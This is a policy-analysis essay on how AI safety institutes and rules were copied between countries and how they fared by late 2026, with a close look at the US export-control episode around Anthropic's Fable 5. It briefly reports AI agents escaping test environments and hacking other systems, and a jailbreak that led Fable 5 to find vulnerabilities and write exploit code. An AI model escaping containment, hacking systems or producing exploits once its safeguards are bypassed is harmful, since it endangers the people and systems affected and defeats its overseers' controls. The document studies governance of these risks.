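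The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It chose a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small centre coordinates projects carried out by universities and other partners. This suited a country with many strong technical universities and no leading frontier developer to test. The projects were to address problems such as bias and deepfakes, using Indian data and reflecting the country's social and linguistic diversity. Safety tests written in English can miss failures that appear in Hindi or Tamil. Singer and colleagues note that the Indian announcement did not discuss the risk that advanced systems would be hard to control, which had been one of Britain's main reasons for building an institute.

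India is unlikely to have invented the institute independently. Chaudhuri's title shows that participants in the Indian debate knew the foreign model and were deciding how far to depart from it, and the government then kept the model's name. The agenda looks domestic, since it follows from India's languages and development needs. Inspiration is therefore the best label, but it is less certain than for the Chinese association because there is no published account, like the one for China, of who proposed the institute or which foreign designs officials studied.

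### What language and access hide

The Chinese evidence is easy to misread because some of its terms are ambiguous. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so translating it as "safety" can make a cybersecurity document look closer to the Western debate than its authors intended. Some Chinese readers take the *Qiushi* term for "intelligence explosion" to mean only a burst of progress.

The evidence that foreigners can find most easily also makes borrowing look more common than it is. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English, and DigiChina found few references to the association on Chinese social media. Chinese organisations write such English-language material for people who already use Western terms. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes talks on AI safety, told The Paper in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that many countries know little about China's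 work on AI governance.

Official Chinese texts may have the opposite bias. Drafters have a political reason to cite Xi's speeches and earlier Chinese initiatives, and little reason to credit a British or American document, so borrowed ideas can appear in policy without their source. Researchers outside the system can't see the drafts. Even with interviews to draw on, Singer and colleagues were unsure which ministry, if any, had backed the association.

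## How well did the borrowed policies hold up?

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but parts of Biden's policy have survived. Almost two years later, the American institute still tests frontier models, and AI laws in California and New York use the compute threshold from the revoked order.

Surviving an election is only one measure of how well a policy holds up. An institute can stop doing useful work while keeping its name and budget, and it can also continue its work after being renamed. When many governments share a policy, it could also fail in many countries at once, which is less likely when each government designs its own.

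*Resilience and robustness in policy design* (Capano and Woo, 2016) offers useful terms for describing how well a policy holds up. It defines robustness as the capacity to keep performing a function when something disturbs the system. This differs from stability, which means staying the same, because a robust policy may have to change a great deal to keep working. Resilience usually means returning to an earlier state. Capano and Woo doubt that governments should aim for this, because the earlier state may have caused the trouble. They prefer the advice of the political scientist John Dryzek, who argued in 1983 for policies that "perform tolerably well across the whole range of scenarios".

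Capano and Woo (2018), in *Designing policy robustness*, associate robust designs with diversity, modularity and redundancy. For model testing, these would mean that testers use different methods, that one part can fail without bringing down the rest, and that someone else can do the job if the first tester can't. They add that robust policies come from a process with several decision-making centres and enough political and technical capacity.

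The concept is harder to apply than it looks, because judging whether a policy's function survived requires first deciding what that function is. For safety institutes, the answer depends heavily on which function is chosen.

### The institute that outlived the order

Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order and could do so without anyone's consent. After the repeal, developers no longer had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations or share their red-teaming results. The institute could continue without the order because it belonged to NIST, a permanent agency, and had signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The policies were modular enough for the institute to outlast the reporting rules, though probably nobody planned it that way.

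On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports that he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but also promised that the center would keep evaluating commercial systems. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name is weak evidence about the center's work, because the whole federal government was replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

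The institute's tasks are better evidence of how well the policy held up. In 2023 the Commerce Department asked it to test advanced models and write guidance on matters such as watermarks and discriminatory algorithms. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists six tasks. The center still makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models and helps write voluntary standards. But it is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and none of the tasks concerns discrimination. It also looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, tracks international competition, and defends American technology against foreign rules it considers unnecessary.

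In 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, a sign of how far those promises had spread. Two years later an American agency assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the same company, now called Z.ai, presumably as an adversary's product.

### The orders of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. The order would have set up a voluntary process and disclaimed any mandatory authority, but a few last-minute phone calls still stopped it, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

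On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the government measures models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing".

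Biden's order covered a wide range of dangers and applied to models above a compute threshold. Trump's applies only to models with certain hacking abilities. A capability threshold doesn't become outdated as training gets more efficient, and Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that he preferred one. But the threshold in Trump's order is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it evenly.

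On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used mandatory export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everybody, three days after their release. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the directive.

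Most of what is known about the reasons for the directive therefore comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) connects the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and concluded that the bypass had exposed no unusual ability. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before. Researchers from the American institute tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

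OpenAI received only a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations on the left and right wrote a joint letter asking for the framework's release.

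### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime. But he argues that the administration's steps together amount to one, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He uses the label again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, and writes that experts across the political spectrum describe the system the same way. People on the right have similar worries. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a government that vets models before release stands between a company and its revenue, and can extract concessions in return for approval.

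OpenAI's experience looks like licensing, since the company waited for approval and then released its model. Anthropic's experience fits less well. A licence normally has published conditions and protects a company that meets them. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, but three days after release it lost the ability to offer the model. American developers now have much of the burden of a licence without the legal certainty.

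Both Anthropic and Conner want Congress to replace the arrangement with a law. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Conner would allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Congress never passed the licensing plans that researchers and companies proposed to it in 2023, so the executive now exercises a similar power without the criteria or appeals that a statute would probably have included.

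### What became of pre-deployment testing

Testing has held up well under Trump if its aim is to let the government examine models before public release. In June 2026 Anthropic described nearly two years of testing with American agencies, a period that includes the change of president. It then promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research.

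Biden's institute may deserve only part of the credit. Conner traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. The administration had dismissed AI safety rules but wanted testing once it saw a model that threatened national security, and it might have wanted this even without an institute. Because of the institute, though, the government already had experienced testers, and companies were already working with them.

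Control of the testing has moved to the Treasury, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency, which lead the work under the June order, while NIST is only consulted. In October the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the institute. They would report to the White House science and cyber directors, whom Lutnick had already invited to co-manage the institute, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

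Testing has survived under other names, but it has done worse as a way to give the public and allied governments an independent check on AI companies. The benchmark is classified, the framework is secret, and in September the US government asked companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own tests.

### Britain kept its institute but passed no law

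The British institute has served three prime ministers from two parties. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 founding paper had included harm to society among the subjects of the institute's early tests, so the institute's remit narrowed much as the American one did. It continued its tests for hacking and dangerous weapons.

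In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished the technology department that housed the institute. Responsibility for AI policy and for dealings with the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the institute would also move there. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet, which no previous AI minister had held, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

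A separate AI taskforce at the centre of government will look for opportunities for growth. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), led the Vaccine Taskforce. Ministers had already used the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for their first AI taskforce in 2023, so British governments have borrowed from their own past at least as readily as from abroad.

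The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Britain is run, thought the abolished department had made sense because it brought related subjects together. But closeness to the prime minister has advantages. The original taskforce had direct access to Rishi Sunak, which probably helped it hire and spend quickly. The AI institute now depends more on the prime minister's interest, which is a risk. Burnham did not need an Act of Parliament to abolish its parent department, and a later prime minister could close the institute just as easily.

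A law would have made that harder. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would make the companies' testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. By early December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The institute has kept its function through two changes of prime minister, but it still depends on the companies, and lately the American government, to let it see the models.

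### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU took longer to act, but its law is harder to undo. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). American threats and industry lobbying did not stop this, partly because the European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have had to agree to change the law.

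Nobody yet knows how well the powers work. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The law has survived every political attack, but if these lawyers are right, it does not apply to some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

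### Did legal form decide what lasted?

| Policy | Legal form | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Executive order | The president | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Early access to American models | Executive order and an unpublished framework | The president | In use since summer 2026 |
| American institute | Administrative body | The commerce secretary, or Congress through its budget | Two new names and narrower tasks, but testing continued |
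| British institute | Administrative body | The prime minister | A new name and a new host, but testing continued |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company promise | The company | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding it | In force, with an ageing compute threshold |
| EU AI Act | Statute | The European Parliament and member states | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026 |

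A policy's legal form affects how easily someone can undo it, but not whether anyone will want to. The two institutes had little legal protection but lasted because successive governments found them useful. Biden's reporting duty cost companies very little, but it had no such support in the new administration.

Statutes are better at preserving a policy's wording than at keeping the policy working as intended. California's threshold will stay at 10²⁶ operations until the legislature changes it, even if efficient developers build frontier models with fewer. In Capano and Woo's terms, the threshold would then be stable but not robust. An executive order is easier to update, but a president can also revoke it.

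The compute threshold in Biden's order survived because it had been borrowed. It disappeared from federal policy when Trump revoked the order, but Californian legislators had already copied it and later put it into law. This case fits well with Capano and Woo's advice to have several centres of decision. There is little sign that other governments gave up laws because Washington had, apart from the delay to the British bill, which was at least partly due to American pressure.

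### The case against shared methods

Political failure in one country did not spread far, but technical failure might, because institutes in different countries that use the same tests will probably miss the same dangers.

Suppose that two institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they run exactly the same test in the same way, the second institute adds nothing and the chance stays at 20 per cent. In general:

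P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a flaw, and the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, both will miss it 12 per cent of the time. That is three times as often as if their tests were independent.

The institutes' methods do overlap. Evaluators in the United States use the British institute's software, and the international network's guide to automated testing builds on a NIST draft. Even Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework recommends biology question sets written by American research groups. Few people can do this work, and some of them have advised more than one government.

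The network's guide also doesn't fully cover AI agents, the kind of system that got out of test environments in 2026. A new institute that relied mainly on the guide would be poorly prepared for the incidents that companies have reported. The gap in the guide doesn't prove that the network's members all overlook agents, since the British institute runs its own simulations of attacks by agents.

### The case for them

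The scarcity of skilled testers is also the best argument for sharing methods. Suppose two institutes working alone would each build a test that misses a flaw 30 per cent of the time, but together they could build one that misses it 10 per cent of the time. If the two separate tests were independent, both would miss the flaw 9 per cent of the time. The shared test is almost as good, and it leaves staff free for other work. Three such independent tests would all miss the flaw only 2.7 per cent of the time, but there would have to be enough specialists to build them.

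Shared methods also help governments decide when to act. Anthropic blamed some of the trouble in June on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It proposes to score each bypass on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's description, the bypass that Amazon found would have scored low on at least the first. Officials with such a scale might have asked for a fix instead of cutting off every foreign user. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so governments that adopted it would be judging companies by a measure that those companies had designed.

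Fable 5 is the best available test of the two arguments. The American government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total examining its safeguards before release. Amazon's researchers still found a bypass that led to a government order. This suggests that another team with its own approach is worth having, even after many others have looked. The case doesn't show that the official testers shared a serious blind spot, because the bypass was narrow and Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard was perfect.

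Experience so far supports using common methods for routine tests, where results need to be comparable, and separate methods for the gravest dangers. The NSA's classified benchmark provides some of that variety by accident, since nobody else can copy it and developers can't easily train their models on it. But its secrecy also prevents allied governments from checking whether it works.

Dependence on the same companies has done more visible harm than dependence on the same tests. In June, a decision by one American department cut off users everywhere from two models. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. RUSI sees the episode as part of a shift in which decisions about access to frontier AI are moving out of open politics and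 into national security. Having ten institutes provides little redundancy if all of them need access to the same few American developers' models and one government can cut off that access.

### Which transfers were faulty?

Dolowitz and Marsh's three kinds of faulty transfer all have candidates here, though some are much more convincing than others.

The clearest case is an incomplete transfer in California, where legislators borrowed a number that Biden's order had treated as provisional but not the procedure for updating it. There was a democratic reason to keep the decision with elected members, but they could have set an expiry date for the number.

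Several governments also copied Britain's institute only in part. It worked because it paid well, hired quickly and had early access to models, but the others mostly copied its name and its lack of legal powers. For Japan and Canada, which expected to rely on partners' tests, this was a reasonable way to save resources in 2024. It looks riskier now that a partner can lose access to models for weeks.

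The criticism that these transfers were uninformed is weaker. The governments that followed Britain in early 2024 had almost no results to study, but no one else did either, including Britain. South Korea had a better chance to learn before its threshold took effect in January 2026, because researchers had been warning for more than a year that efficient training would weaken such thresholds. But its officials could not have known how little compute Anthropic's leading models would need, because the company did not disclose this until that December.

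The most serious possibility is the inappropriate transfer of testing by consent. The arrangement suits the United States, where the government has other ways to pressure developers that refuse. A country with a small market and no leading developer can offer companies little except useful findings. Singapore and India partly avoided this problem by giving their institutes work that needs no early access to foreign models, such as testing finished applications or finding failures in local languages.
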